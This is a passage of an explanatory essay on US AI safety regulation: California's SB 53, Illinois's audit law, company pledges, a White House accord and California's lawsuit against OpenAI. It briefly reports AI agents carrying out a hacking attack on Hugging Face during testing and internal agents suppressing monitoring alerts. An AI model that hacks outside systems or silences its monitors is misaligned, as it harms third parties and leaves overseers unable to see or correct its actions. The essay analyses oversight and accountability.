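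That is an argument against writing particular tests into law, but not against checking whether companies follow their own rules.

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring independent audits of large developers. It became the first state to do so when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

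From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer's payments must not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material departures. The developer has 30 days to publish the report with redactions.

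An auditor would have had to decide which reading of OpenAI's rule was right, and that decision would have been public. But the audit could have come months after the release. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, even if the fee does not formally depend on the findings.

Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the framework is easy to follow. She therefore wants independent minimum standards as well as audits. The new AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is starting to build the means for outside verification, but it would still need good standards to check against.

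Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to set such standards. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, and competing private bodies, licensed by the government, would develop the technical methods. This could keep tests up to date without letting each developer write its own rules. But the private bodies might compete for developers' business by being lenient, so the government would need enough expertise to notice this and withdraw a licence.

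Congress could also override the state laws before anyone has tried these ideas. In March 2026 the White House recommended legislation that would override state AI laws without replacing them with federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. Under SB 53's own terms, federal law prevails where the two conflict.

### The promises of September 2026

While the states were writing laws, the companies made new voluntary promises. Dario Amodei proposed in a 12 September essay that outside evaluators be placed inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

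Embedded evaluators could fill a gap in the laws, since they might see an internal model months before a release report was due. The public would gain more if the evaluators could choose their own tests and publish their findings without the company's approval. METR and Apollo Research had access to many earlier models, but usually for a short time and on terms the developer set.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Like the Illinois law, the accord calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for companies that ignore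 it. It therefore adds little to the White House commitments of 2023 unless the auditors publish what they find.

### Have the laws changed practice?

The laws have led to new documents, including Anthropic's compliance framework, and they may explain why SpaceXAI tends to publish model cards when its models reach the EU. It is hard to credit them with making reports more punctual, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already publishing reports on release day for their main models in the second half of 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

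SpaceXAI was late at least twice after that date, with its cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5. These look like breaches of SB 53 if both models exceeded the computing threshold and the company had not published the required summaries elsewhere. The company also published no account of its June revision, which removed its limit on dishonesty, although SB 53 requires a justification for material changes to a legal framework. These cases are simpler than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex because a late report raises no dispute over the meaning of "in conjunction with". California has not announced a case about any of them.

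It is less clear whether SB 53 required a report for the updated Deep Think, which Google released in February without publishing new results. The law requires a report for a "substantially modified" model but leaves each developer to explain in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

At the end of September, California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of an inquiry into a different matter, the Hugging Face attack. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

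California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accused OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

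OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major developer had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI reportedly rests on older laws. CBS News names public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes as a ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Neither report mentions SB 53. The choice makes sense because Bonta wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Under SB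 53, he could seek only a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The attack also happened during testing, whereas much of SB 53 concerns what a company publishes.

The suit could still affect safety reporting, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence, including its October report that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Companies' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. But Bonta also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations, so publishing less carries a legal risk too.
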